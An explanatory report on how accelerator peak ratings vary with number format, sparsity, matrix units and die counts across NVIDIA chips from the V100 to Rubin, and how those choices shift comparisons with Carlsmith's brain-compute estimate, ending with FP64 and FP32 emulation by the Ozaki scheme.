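# Precision and sparsity conventions in accelerator peak ratings, and what they do to comparisons with the brain

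## What do a chip's peak rating and a brain estimate each count?

AI accelerators are chips that specialise in the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). Chipmakers publish peak ratings for each chip, which give the number of arithmetic operations it would do per second if every arithmetic unit worked in every clock cycle. Neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers have tried to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to match what the human brain does, and this report calls each of their answers a brain estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the two kinds of figure to make well-known forecasts of the year in which hardware would match the brain.

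Chip peak ratings and brain estimates are both usually given in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, with one multiplication or one addition counting as one operation. A chip's rating counts operations that its circuits can perform, and the designers know exactly how many bits go in and come out of each one. No one has observed floating-point operations in a brain, so a brain estimate counts the operations a computer would perform to run a model that does the brain's job.

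### Floating-point numbers and the multiply-add

A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation. It has a sign, some significant digits, and an exponent that sets how far the point shifts. For example, −6.5 × 10³ has a minus sign, the digits 6.5 and the exponent 3. Computers do this in base 2, and the number format sets the total number of bits and how many each part gets. FP32, or "single precision", has 32 bits, and FP64 has 64. BF16, a 16-bit format for AI, has 8 bits for the exponent, which determines its range, and 7 for the significant digits, which determine its precision, according to *LEONARDO* (2023), a description of the European supercomputer of that name. The remaining bit holds the sign.

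NVIDIA (2022), introducing its H100 GPU, described two even smaller formats, both 8-bit (FP8): E4M3, with 4 exponent bits and 3 for the significant digits, and E5M2, with 5 and 2. The number 13 is 1.625 × 2³. E4M3 can store it exactly, but the next value up is 14, so 13.4 becomes 13. E5M2 has only 12 and 14 in that range, so even 13 has to be rounded. BF16 has steps of one sixteenth there and stores 13.4 as 13.375. On the H100, FP8 takes half the storage of BF16 and runs at twice the rate. Differences in format are a large part of why the chip's highest rating is more than a hundred times its lowest.

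A neural network spends most of its running time on multiply-adds, a × b + c. Each one multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. Chips do this as a single "fused" instruction, which rounds once, whereas separate multiply and add instructions would round twice, as *NVIDIA Tensor Core Programmability, Performance & Precision* (2018) explains. Chipmakers still count it as two operations, because the chip does both a multiplication and an addition. NVIDIA's V100 GPU of 2017 can do 40,960 multiply-adds per clock cycle in its fastest units, which chipmakers count as 81,920 floating-point operations, twice the number you would get by counting multiply-adds.

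### From arithmetic units to a peak rating

Two kinds of circuit on a GPU do multiply-adds. A vector unit does them separately, each on its own numbers. A matrix unit, NVIDIA's "tensor core", multiplies small blocks of numbers at once and is much faster. The same formula gives the peak rating for either:

peak rating = number of units × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate

For the H100 in its SXM version, the one that goes into large servers, the first number is easy to find. NVIDIA lists 132 processor blocks ("streaming multiprocessors") with four matrix units each, so 528 in all. Each matrix unit does 512 BF16 multiply-adds per cycle, or 1,024 operations. The matrix units run at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second (1.83 GHz). Hence:

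528 × 1,024 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion operations per second

The clock speed is easy to get wrong when calculating a peak rating. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a 2026 paper on monitoring large numbers of GPUs, reports that the H100's processor blocks can reach 1.98 GHz, but its matrix units stop at 1.83 GHz in the lower-precision formats. Using the higher clock speed would give about 1,070 trillion operations per second, which is 8% too high.

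In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How to calculate the Tensor Core FP16 performance of H100?*, a user had the same trouble with the PCIe version of the chip, which has fewer blocks and a lower clock rate. The user could not reproduce the published rating of 756 trillion operations per second and asked whether NVIDIA had measured it. A reply showed that the formula works if the number of operations per block per cycle doubles with each generation, from 1,024 on the V100 to 2,048 on the A100 and 4,096 on the H100. Dividing each published rating by the chip's total operations per cycle then gives a plausible clock rate, such as 1.62 GHz for the PCIe H100.

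A peak rating is the result of a multiplication, so someone can calculate it before the chip is final. NVIDIA's H100 whitepaper gave a preliminary BF16 rating of 1,000 trillion operations per second in the same table that listed the clock rate as "Not Finalized".

The 989 trillion is a dense rating, which counts only operations the chip performs. A sparse rating also counts operations the chip skips because one of the numbers is a known zero, and for the H100 this doubles the figure. A sustained rate is the number of operations per second measured on real work. *Hierarchical Roofline Performance Analysis for Deep Learning Applications* (2020) reports one for a V100 multiplying large square matrices. Multiplying two M-by-M matrices takes M³ multiply-adds, each counted as two operations, so the paper divides 2 × M³ by the running time. With M at 32,768, the chip sustained 103.7 trillion operations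 per second, completing about 70 trillion operations in roughly two thirds of a second.

Readers looking for the dense BF16 rating on NVIDIA's H100 product page may pick up the wrong number. The BF16 row lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. NVIDIA (2024) explains in a datasheet for the same chip that this figure includes sparsity and that the rating without it is half as high. The product page does list 989 trillion, but as the sparse rating for TF32, a different format.

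### From synapses to a brain estimate

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) contains one of the most detailed brain estimates. Carlsmith wrote it for the funder Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He considers four methods and puts most weight on one that starts from the brain's mechanisms and estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to reproduce the signals that brain cells send one another.

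The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre to its synapses, the junctions with other neurons, and at each synapse it can raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The synapse's weight summarises the size of this change. One spike arriving at one synapse is a synaptic event. The core of the estimate is the number of synaptic events per second multiplied by the number of FLOPs assigned to each event.

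Most estimates that Carlsmith found put the number of synapses at 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. For the firing rate he uses 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which is lower than many earlier authors assumed (some went as high as 100). His main reason is that spikes use a lot of energy. A 2003 study of the brain's energy use by Peter Lennie put the average rate in the cortex at 0.16 per second and calculated that a rate of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrode recordings tend to show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10, and if 10 is right, the top of his range rises tenfold.

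The brain estimate also depends on how many FLOPs each event takes. The low estimate is one FLOP, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage when a spike arrives. No multiplication is needed because a spike either arrives or doesn't. (An H100's matrix unit cannot add without also multiplying, so it would use a multiply-add for this event, which the peak rating counts as two FLOPs.) Carlsmith's high estimate is 100 FLOPs. That covers a proposal by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who counts 40 FLOPs for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over some milliseconds. The remainder leaves room for whatever else the simple model misses.

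| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

Besides simulating synapses, a model must compute when each neuron fires. In a shorter summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, which for 10¹¹ neurons gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the same range as for synapses. The upper end would cover the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of differential equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, though he expects many computational neuroscientists to think that much detail unnecessary. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range, though he is less sure, and he guesses that the brain's other signalling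 mechanisms add comparatively little.

Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 1,000 trillion per second. He thinks it more likely than not that this is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. One research group needed a seven-layer neural network to imitate a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron, and if every neuron required something similar, the total could reach about 10²¹. He finds the case for lower figures stronger, partly because noise and redundancy among neurons may make it unnecessary to model each one. He also asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative, with good reason, since the published estimates surveyed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* run from 10¹² to 10²⁸.

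Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ figure estimates how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares the problem to working out whether you have enough bricks to bridge a river, when the only bridge you know of is an old one. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives you a number that is enough, though not necessarily the smallest. If it is steel, asking how many bricks it "equals" has no clear answer, but you can still ask how many would do the same job. The estimate therefore doesn't require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP. It would still hold if the brain turned out to work quite differently, so long as a computer with that much computing power could perform the tasks.

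A FLOP/s figure also covers only arithmetic, but a computer needs memory too, and it has to move data to its arithmetic units in time. Carlsmith's budget assumes the computer has enough of everything else to use its arithmetic units fully. In practice, memory and data movement can be harder constraints than arithmetic. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, lacked the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing those weights would take 125,000 H100s.

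Carlsmith states a number format for only some of the figures behind his central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. When he counts a synaptic event as one FLOP, he notes that a standard FLOP has 32 bits and a half-precision one 16, reviews evidence on how finely synapses and voltages vary, and writes, "I'd guess that 8 bits would be adequate." He labels the resulting 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for synapses "8-bit", but in the next sentence says that he will stop specifying the precision. His 100-FLOP synaptic event, his estimates for firing decisions and the central figure of 10¹⁵ therefore have no stated format. The 8-bit guess doesn't readily extend to all of them, because it concerned a single addition, and a simulation that solves differential equations over thousands of small time steps may well need more.

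### The crossing date

The crossing date is when a chip's rating first equals a chosen brain estimate. The rating deserves as much attention as the brain estimate, which is the input people tend to argue about.

Suppose the brain estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Whether a single H100 matches it depends on which of the chip's peak ratings is used. Its FP32 rating on vector units is 67 trillion FLOP/s, about a fifteenth of the estimate. Its dense BF16 rating on matrix units is 989 trillion, about 1% below the estimate. Its sparse BF16 and dense FP8 ratings are both 1,979 trillion, almost twice the estimate, and its sparse FP8 rating is 3,958 trillion, almost four times the estimate.

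A 1% shortfall is tiny compared with the factor of 10,000 that the brain estimate spans, but it is enough to change the year on a chart. The H100 crossed the line in dense BF16 when NVIDIA announced it in 2022 if we use its preliminary rating of 1,000 trillion operations per second, but it never crossed under its final rating. A forecaster who counted 8-bit integer operations with sparsity could have put the crossing two years earlier, because NVIDIA rates the older A100 at 1,248 trillion of those per second, compared with 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP32.

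## Why does one chip carry ratings more than a thousandfold apart?

Rubin is the GPU that NVIDIA put into full production in 2026. As of November 2026, NVIDIA's product page rates it at 33 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 35,000 trillion in FP4, about 1,060 times as many. Both are dense ratings. (The page also has a sparse FP4 rating of 50,000 trillion.) The other formats lie in between, and the causes differ from one step to the next:

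| Step | Trillion operations per second | Factor | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 to FP32 | 33 to 130 | 3.9 | Half the bits, and few FP64 circuits |
| FP32 to TF32 | 130 to 2,000 | 15 | Matrix units instead of vector units |
| TF32 to BF16 | 2,000 to 4,000 | 2 | Half the bits |
| BF16 to FP8 | 4,000 to 17,500 | 4.4 | Half the bits, and a design that favours FP8 |
| FP8 to FP4 | 17,500 to 35,000 | 2 | Half the bits |

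### Vector units and matrix units

Most of the gain in rating from FP32 to TF32 comes from moving the work to a different circuit, not from changing the number format. On the H100, the FP32 rating on vector units is 67 trillion operations per second and the TF32 rating on matrix units is 495 trillion, a factor of 7.4. TF32 has fewer significant digits than FP32, so precision might explain part of that. FP16, a 16-bit format, allows a cleaner test because both kinds of unit can use it. *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations In Scientific Applications* (Dongarra, Gunnels and colleagues, 2024) lists FP16 ratings for the H200, an H100 with more memory. They are 134 trillion on vector units and 989 trillion on matrix units, which is also a factor of 7.4, with no change of format.

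The H100's dense FP8 rating is about thirty times its FP32 rating. Narrower numbers account for a factor of four and the matrix units account for the rest, although it is easy to attribute the whole difference to precision.

Matrix units are faster mainly because they fetch fewer numbers for each calculation. Google's engineers said at Hot Chips (2019) that when a conventional processor multiplies matrices, most of the energy goes on control logic and on reading and writing nearby memory. A matrix unit fetches each number once and uses it many times. In an example from Dongarra and colleagues, the unit multiplies a 16-by-8 block of numbers by an 8-by-16 block. That takes 2,048 multiply-adds but only 256 input numbers, so each input is used in 16 multiply-adds. A vector unit doing the same multiply-adds one by one would read two inputs for each, or 4,096 in all.

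Matrix instructions also leave the chip with fewer instructions to handle. According to NVIDIA (2020), one FP64 matrix instruction on the A100 replaces eight separate instructions on the V100.

The speed advantage of matrix units over vector units depends on the chip and the number format. In FP16, Dongarra and colleagues list figures that make the matrix units 4 times as fast on the V100, 7.4 times on the H200 and 28 times on the B200, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2024. In FP64, the matrix units are rated twice as fast on the H200, but both kinds of unit have the same rating on the B200. The matrix rating applies only to work that a programmer can arrange as matrix multiplication, and everything else runs at the vector rating.

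Google's AI chips, called TPUs, also have both matrix and vector units, but their terminology is easily confused with NVIDIA's. *How to Think About TPUs*, part of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, uses "TensorCore" for the whole processing core, including the vector unit, while NVIDIA uses it for the matrix unit alone.

### The bits in each format

Within the matrix units, the width of the numbers explains most of what is left. The formats divide their bits like this:

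| Format | Sign | Exponent | Stored digits | Significant digits | Digit-by-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | 53 | 2,809 |
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 576 |
| TF32 | 1 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 121 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 121 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Each format has one more significant digit than it stores, because the first significant digit of a binary number is always 1 and can be left out. For example, 13 is 1.101 × 2³ in binary, and E4M3 stores only the 101 from the 1.101. Numbers very close to zero are an exception, and the formats handle them separately.

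The last column shows why higher precision requires larger circuits. A multiplier circuit does long multiplication, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other. To multiply 13 by 11, or 1101 by 1011 in binary, it forms 4 × 4 = 16 one-bit products and adds them up. Doubling the number of digits quadruples the number of products. WikiChip, a reference site on chips, calculates these squares for FP32, FP16 and BF16. They fit Google Cloud's explanation for choosing BF16 for TPUs, which is that a multiplier's size scales with the square of the number of digits and that BF16 multipliers are about half the size of FP16 ones (64 versus 121 in the table).

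Exponents need much less circuitry, because you add them when you multiply two floating-point numbers, and an adder grows only in proportion to its width. BF16 can therefore keep all 8 of FP32's exponent bits, and so its full range, with a multiplier that needs about a ninth as many one-bit products as FP32's.

Even one fewer significant binary digit can make a circuit noticeably smaller. *The AetherFloat Family* (2026) proposes an 8-bit format with three significant digits, which needs a 3 × 3 multiplier array instead of the 4 × 4 array E4M3 needs. The complete multiply-add circuit is 33% smaller, although the two formats also differ in other ways.

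### Why half the width gives twice the rate

If multiplier area were the only limit, halving the digits would let a designer fit four times as many multipliers on the chip. The ratings usually just double. The A100 shows the pattern best, because NVIDIA gave its matrix units ratings all the way down to one-bit numbers:

| A100 format | Bits each input occupies | Trillion operations per second | Bits × rating |
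|---|---|---|---|
| TF32 | 32 | 156 | 4,992 |
| BF16 | 16 | 312 | 4,992 |
| INT8 (8-bit integers) | 8 | 624 | 4,992 |
| INT4 (4-bit integers) | 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 |
| Binary | 1 | 4,992 | 4,992 |

Multiplying a format's width in bits by its peak rate gives the same product every time. TF32 counts as 32 bits here because its inputs arrive as ordinary FP32 numbers. The product is also constant across the H100's matrix formats from TF32 to FP8, and across the B200's from TF32 to FP4. Most likely, a matrix unit takes in a fixed number of bits per cycle, and designers include enough multipliers to use them all. Halving the width of each number would then double how many the unit can process per cycle.

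It makes sense that the supply of data would limit a chip's speed more than the multipliers do. *Learning from Students*, a 2024 paper on number formats for language models, assumes that the multiply-add circuits occupy about 10% of an AI chip and the memory system 60%. The paper also notes that the area of a multiplier grows with the square of the bit width, while the area of the circuits that hold the running sum grows only in proportion to it, so at low precision the running sum can take more area than the multiplication.

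FP64 doesn't fit the pattern. Its rating on the A100's matrix units is an eighth of TF32's, although its numbers take only twice as much memory. An FP64 multiplication needs 23 times as many one-bit products as a TF32 one, so the area of the multipliers probably matters most here.

A narrower format doesn't always bring a higher rating. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024), a presentation by NVIDIA engineers, lists how many multiply-adds each of the chip's processor blocks does per cycle: 4,096 in FP16, 8,192 in FP8 and 16,384 in FP4. FP6, a 6-bit format, has the same figure as FP8, so it saves memory but isn't any faster.

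### The format of the running sum

When NVIDIA gives an FP8 rating, "FP8" describes the numbers being multiplied. The running sum of the products needs more digits. Suppose a chip adds 4,096 products one at a time, each equal to 1, and keeps the sum in FP16. The sum stops growing at 2,048, because above that FP16 can store only even numbers and 2,048 + 1 rounds back down to 2,048. An FP32 sum would stop growing in the same way only at about 16.8 million.

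NVIDIA's H100 white paper lists FP16 and FP32 running sums for the chip's FP8 matrix units. Half of the operations in a peak rating are additions, so half of the operations in an "FP8" rating are done at a higher precision than FP8. This matters for the comparison with the brain because Carlsmith's 8-bit guess was about an addition, and the matrix units add in 16 or 32 bits.

The extra digits in the running sum take up a good deal of the circuit. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) estimates that an FP8 multiply-add circuit needs 53% more logic gates than an INT8 one if it keeps its running sum in 16 bits, and 183% more if it uses 32 bits. Going from 16 to 32 bits therefore makes the FP8 circuit about 85% larger, with no change to its multiplier. Floating-point addition also takes extra steps at any width. As *INT v.s. FP* (2025) explains, the circuit has to compare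 the two exponents, shift one of the numbers until the digits line up, add them, and put the result back into standard form. At the same width, a floating-point multiplier is usually smaller than an integer one, but a floating-point adder is larger.

### TF32 and scaled FP4

Two of the names on NVIDIA's list give a poor idea of how many bits take part in the arithmetic.

TF32 (TensorFloat-32) is, despite its name, a 19-bit format: one sign bit, 8 exponent bits as in FP32, and 10 stored digits as in FP16. A program gives the chip ordinary FP32 numbers, the matrix unit drops the last 13 bits of each, and the result comes out as FP32. An input of 13.4 becomes about 13.398, while FP32 would be within a millionth of the right value. NVIDIA introduced TF32 with the A100 so that people training neural networks in FP32, which until then ran on the vector units, could use the matrix units without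 changing their programs.

The "32" therefore describes the storage, and a TF32 rating shouldn't be used as an FP32 one. NVIDIA's marketing doesn't always distinguish the two. Its H100 product page lists a thousand trillion operations per second for "single-precision matrix-multiply operations" using TF32, but single precision is FP32, and the figure is the sparse TF32 rating. Something similar can happen on a TPU, where the compiler automatically converts FP32 to BF16, as Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16* describes.

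An FP4 number has only four bits, too few to be of much use on its own. Apart from the sign, it can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. NVIDIA's version, NVFP4, adds block scaling, in which each group of 16 neighbouring numbers shares a scale factor stored in FP8. Suppose the largest number in a group is 13.4. Dividing by a scale of 2.25 gives 5.96, which rounds to 6 and stands for 13.5. A neighbour of 8 becomes 3.56, rounds to 4 and stands for 9. A neighbour of 1 ends up as 1.125. These errors are large by the standards of other formats, but without the scale FP4 could not represent 13.4, because its largest value is 6.

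NVFP4 uses 4 bits for each number plus an 8-bit scale shared by 16 numbers, which comes to 4.5 bits per number. (A further FP32 scale covers the whole matrix and adds a negligible amount per number.) This agrees with NVIDIA's statement, in an article on its Blackwell Ultra chip design, that NVFP4 needs about 1.8 times less memory than FP8.

Language models can lose very little accuracy at lower precision. Tirumala and Wong report that Nemotron-4 340B, a large NVIDIA model, scored 81.1 on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in both BF16 and FP4. This is NVIDIA's own measurement on one test, and it is weak evidence of how well a simulation of neurons would work in FP4.

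Rubin can store weights in even fewer bits. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a mode in which each weight is a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. Each group of 512 weights shares one table, so storage comes to 3.125 bits per weight, including the table. The matrix unit looks up each value and multiplies in FP8, so "3-bit" would be accurate for the chip's weight storage but not for its arithmetic.

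### How designers divide the silicon

An FP64 multiplier is necessarily bigger than an FP4 one, but designers choose how many of each to put on a chip, and NVIDIA's have changed the mix several times. The table gives dense ratings for six generations, in trillions of operations per second.

| Format | V100 (2017) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | B200 (2024) | B300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
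| FP64, vector | 7.8 | 9.7 | 34 | 37 | 1.3 | 33 |
| FP64, matrix | – | 19.5 | 67 | 37 | 1.3 | – |
| FP32, vector | 15.7 | 19.5 | 67 | 75 | 75 | 130 |
| TF32, matrix | – | 156 | 495 | 1,125 | 1,125 | 2,000 |
| BF16, matrix | 125 (FP16) | 312 | 989 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| INT8 | 62 | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 | about 190 | 250 |
| FP8, matrix | – | – | 1,979 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 |
| FP4, matrix | – | – | – | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 |
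| Highest floating-point rating ÷ lowest | 16 | 32 | 58 | 240 | about 10,000 | 1,060 |

Most of the V100 column comes from a datasheet by NVIDIA (2019). For the B200 and B300, NVIDIA publishes totals for boards that hold eight GPUs, and most of the matrix ratings are sparse. The table's figures are these totals divided by eight, then halved if the rating is sparse. The same designs have slightly higher ratings in NVIDIA's larger rack systems, which allow each GPU more power. In those systems, the FP4 rating is 10,000 for the B200 design and 15,000 for the B300 design.

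The B300, the main Blackwell Ultra product, has the widest spread by far. It has 208 billion transistors, the same number as the B200. Compared with the B200, NVIDIA raised the FP4 rating by half, left FP8, BF16 and FP32 unchanged, cut INT8 by a factor of more than 20, and cut FP64 by a factor of about 30. The resulting FP64 rating, roughly 1.3 trillion operations per second, is a sixth of the V100's from eight years earlier. NVIDIA's article on Blackwell Ultra emphasizes the FP4 gain and gives no FP64 rating.

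The area saved presumably went to the things language models use most, such as FP4 and the circuit for exponentials, which are used to calculate how much weight each word in the input gets. NVIDIA doubled the speed of that circuit, but none of the ratings in the table reflects this.

The extra FP4 speed comes from adding more products at a time. Ibarra and colleagues describe an FP4 instruction that adds up to 96 products at a time on Blackwell Ultra and up to 128 on Rubin. Rubin's figure is double that of the original Blackwell, which must therefore have been 64, so Blackwell Ultra's is one and a half times the original. The product of bits and rating had stayed constant from the A100 to the B200, but it changed here because NVIDIA sped up only FP4.

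NVIDIA did so again with Rubin. In another article, it states that Rubin doubles the matrix units' throughput per cycle, but it doesn't name a format. Ibarra and colleagues specify FP8 and FP4, and the ratings support this. Rubin has 224 processor blocks. If each does 4,096 BF16 multiply-adds per cycle, as on Blackwell, the BF16 rating of 4,000 trillion operations per second implies a plausible clock rate of 2.18 GHz. If that number had doubled, the clock rate would be 1.09 GHz, far slower than that of any recent chip in the series. For FP8, doubling Blackwell's number gives a plausible 2.38 GHz. This is why Rubin's FP8 rating is 4.4 times its BF16 rating, while the factor on earlier chips was 2.

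Halving the width from FP32 to FP16 doesn't raise the vector units' rating by a fixed factor either. The FP16 rating was twice the FP32 rating on the V100, four times on the A100 and twice on the H100, but the two were the same on the B200.

Rubin's FP64 rating is back up at 33 trillion, about the same as the H100's. In its technical description of the Rubin platform, NVIDIA justifies stopping there by arguing that scientific programs which don't consist mainly of matrix multiplication spend their time waiting for data. Once a chip has enough FP64 units to keep up with its memory, more of them would sit idle. For matrix multiplication in FP64, NVIDIA now relies on emulation with low-precision units. Scientists who need native FP64 may find this less persuasive, but it explains why the rating is about the same as in 2022 while memory and low-precision arithmetic have become much faster.

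The apparent growth of computing power therefore depends heavily on which row of the table one reads. From the V100 to Rubin, the rating for FP64 on vector units grew about fourfold, FP32 eightfold and 16-bit matrix arithmetic 32-fold. The highest dense floating-point rating of each chip grew 280-fold, partly because 4-bit numbers replaced 16-bit ones. NVIDIA's INT8 ratings, by contrast, fell sharply in 2025.

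### One GPU, two dies

The word "GPU" has also changed meaning. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the machines that print chips can't make one much larger than about 800 square millimetres. The H100 is one die of nearly that size. Tirumala and Wong describe Blackwell as two such GPUs "merged into one", with a fast link between them, and software treats the pair as a single device. Rubin also has two dies.

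NVIDIA has switched between counting packages and counting dies as GPUs. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside, each containing two dies. In 2025 it announced that it would count dies from Rubin onwards, which would have made the next rack the NVL144, although it still had 72 packages. By 2026 it had gone back to counting packages, and the Rubin rack is also called NVL72. If NVIDIA had kept to counting dies, a Rubin "GPU" would have a dense FP4 rating of 17,500 trillion operations per second.

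The product page can also cause confusion because it has separate columns for the rack, a "superchip" with two GPUs, and a single GPU. The superchip's figures are twice those of a single GPU and four times those of a die.

Much of the apparent progress in chip design comes from the change from one die to two. The two-die B200's dense BF16 rating is 2.3 times that of the single-die H100, but only 14% higher per die.

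## Can several low-precision operations do the work of one high-precision operation?

Several low-precision operations can do the work of one high-precision operation in matrix multiplication, and NVIDIA relies on this to make up for the FP64 circuits it has left off its chips. Its software uses a technique called emulation, which cuts each FP64 number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on low-precision matrix units and reassembles the result. An emulated rating is the rate of high-precision operations achieved this way. Emulation also shows how much low-precision work a chip has to do for one high-precision result, which gives a conversion rate between formats.

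### The Ozaki scheme by hand

The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, divides it into three steps: slicing the numbers, multiplying the slices, and adding up the products.

Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers, though it can add longer ones, and we want 4,732 × 6,815 + 56 × 2,140. (Matrix multiplication consists of many sums like this one.) We first slice each number into its top two and bottom two digits, so 4,732 becomes 47 and 32. The 56 has to line up with the 4,732, so it becomes 0 and 56. Then we multiply every kind of slice by every other:

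| Slices | Calculation | Result | Scale | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top × top | 47 × 68 + 0 × 21 | 3,196 | 10,000 | 31,960,000 |
| Top × bottom | 47 × 15 + 0 × 40 | 705 | 100 | 70,500 |
| Bottom × top | 32 × 68 + 56 × 21 | 3,352 | 100 | 335,200 |
| Bottom × bottom | 32 × 15 + 56 × 40 | 2,720 | 1 | 2,720 |

Adding the contributions gives 32,368,420, which is exactly right.

A GPU does the same in binary, for whole matrices. The top slices of all the numbers in a matrix form one low-precision matrix, the next slices form another, and the matrix units multiply these in pairs. This step is exact as long as the slices are short enough for the running sum to hold every digit.

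Two slices per number take four products, and *s* slices take *s*², the same growth as in a multiplier circuit. NVIDIA's Harun Bayraktar gave the setting for FP64 on 8-bit integer units in a 2025 talk, *Precision Redefined*: seven slices, which hold 55 binary digits. FP64 has 53. Each further slice adds eight digits:

| Binary digits kept | Slices | Slice products |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 5 | 25 |
| 47 | 6 | 36 |
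| 55 | 7 | 49 |
| 63 | 8 | 64 |
| 71 | 9 | 81 |

A program can skip some of these products. In the example above, bottom × bottom contributes less than 0.01% of the answer. With seven slices per number, skipping the pairs whose products fall below the last digit needed cuts 49 multiplications to 28.

The number of slices also depends on how many products are added together, because the running sum has limited precision. FP16 has 11 significant digits, so five slices are enough for FP64 when summing eight products. For sums of 4,096 products, Mukunoki calculates that FP16 needs eight shorter slices to keep the FP32 running sum within its 24 digits. That makes 64 slice products, against 121 for FP8. Since FP8 usually runs twice as fast, the two formats take about the same time. For sums of 32,768 products, both formats need 121 slice products, so FP8 usually takes about half as long.

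### Nine BF16 products for FP32

FP32 is easier to emulate. It has 24 significant bits and BF16 has 8, so three BF16 slices per number and nine products per multiplication are enough. BF16 also covers the same range of exponents, so one fixed procedure can handle ordinary FP32 inputs.

NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* reports a test of this method on ecTrans, a program used in European weather forecasting. With emulation, the matrix products ran 2.4 times as fast as in native FP32 and were at least as accurate. TF32, which has 19 bits despite its name, gave errors in wind velocity so large that NVIDIA left them off its charts. An emulated FP32 rating, unlike a TF32 rating, can therefore substitute for a native FP32 rating in matrix work.

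### Fewer products with remainders

A newer version, Ozaki II, avoids this quadratic growth by using the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you recover a whole number from its remainders if you know roughly how large it is.

We can calculate 23 × 31 from remainders if we know the answer is below 990. Dividing 23 by 9, 10 and 11 leaves 5, 3 and 1, and dividing 31 by the same numbers leaves 4, 1 and 9. Three small multiplications, one for each divisor, give 20, 3 and 9, and 20 leaves 2 when divided by 9. The answer is 713, the only number below 990 (9 × 10 × 11) that leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 9. The number of small multiplications grows roughly in proportion to the number of digits, because longer numbers need more divisors.

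To emulate FP64 on FP8 units, *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses 12 divisors. Each divisor takes three FP8 products, and one extra product brings the total to 37, instead of 121.

*DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) reproduces 8-bit integer products bit for bit using even FP4, which Mukunoki had dismissed in 2025 as too small to be practical. The method writes whole numbers in base 13, using doubled FP4 values as digits. These are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, with either sign. The numbers missing below 13 are 5, 7, 9, 10 and 11, and each is 13 minus a number on the list, so any whole number can be written this way. For example, 100 is 8 × 13 − 4.

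### The exchange rate

NVIDIA lists these ratings, in trillions of operations per second:

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, vector | 67 | 80 | 130 |
| FP32, matrix | 67 | 227 (emulated) | 400 (emulated) |
| FP64, vector | 34 | 40 | 33 |
| FP64, matrix | 67 | 150 (emulated) | 200 (emulated) |

An emulated rating counts only the high-precision operations the user asked for, not the low-precision operations used to carry them out. Dividing the low-precision rating by the emulated one gives the number of low-precision operations that take as long as one emulated operation. The Blackwell column is for the rack version, which does 2,500 trillion BF16 operations per second, so one emulated FP32 operation takes as long as 11 BF16 operations. On Rubin, it takes as long as 10. The method needs at least nine BF16 operations for each emulated FP32 operation, so very little time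 is spent on anything else.

Emulated FP64 operations take longer. Each takes about as much time as 33 INT8 or FP8 operations on Blackwell (5,000 ÷ 150), or 88 FP8 operations on Rubin (17,500 ÷ 200).

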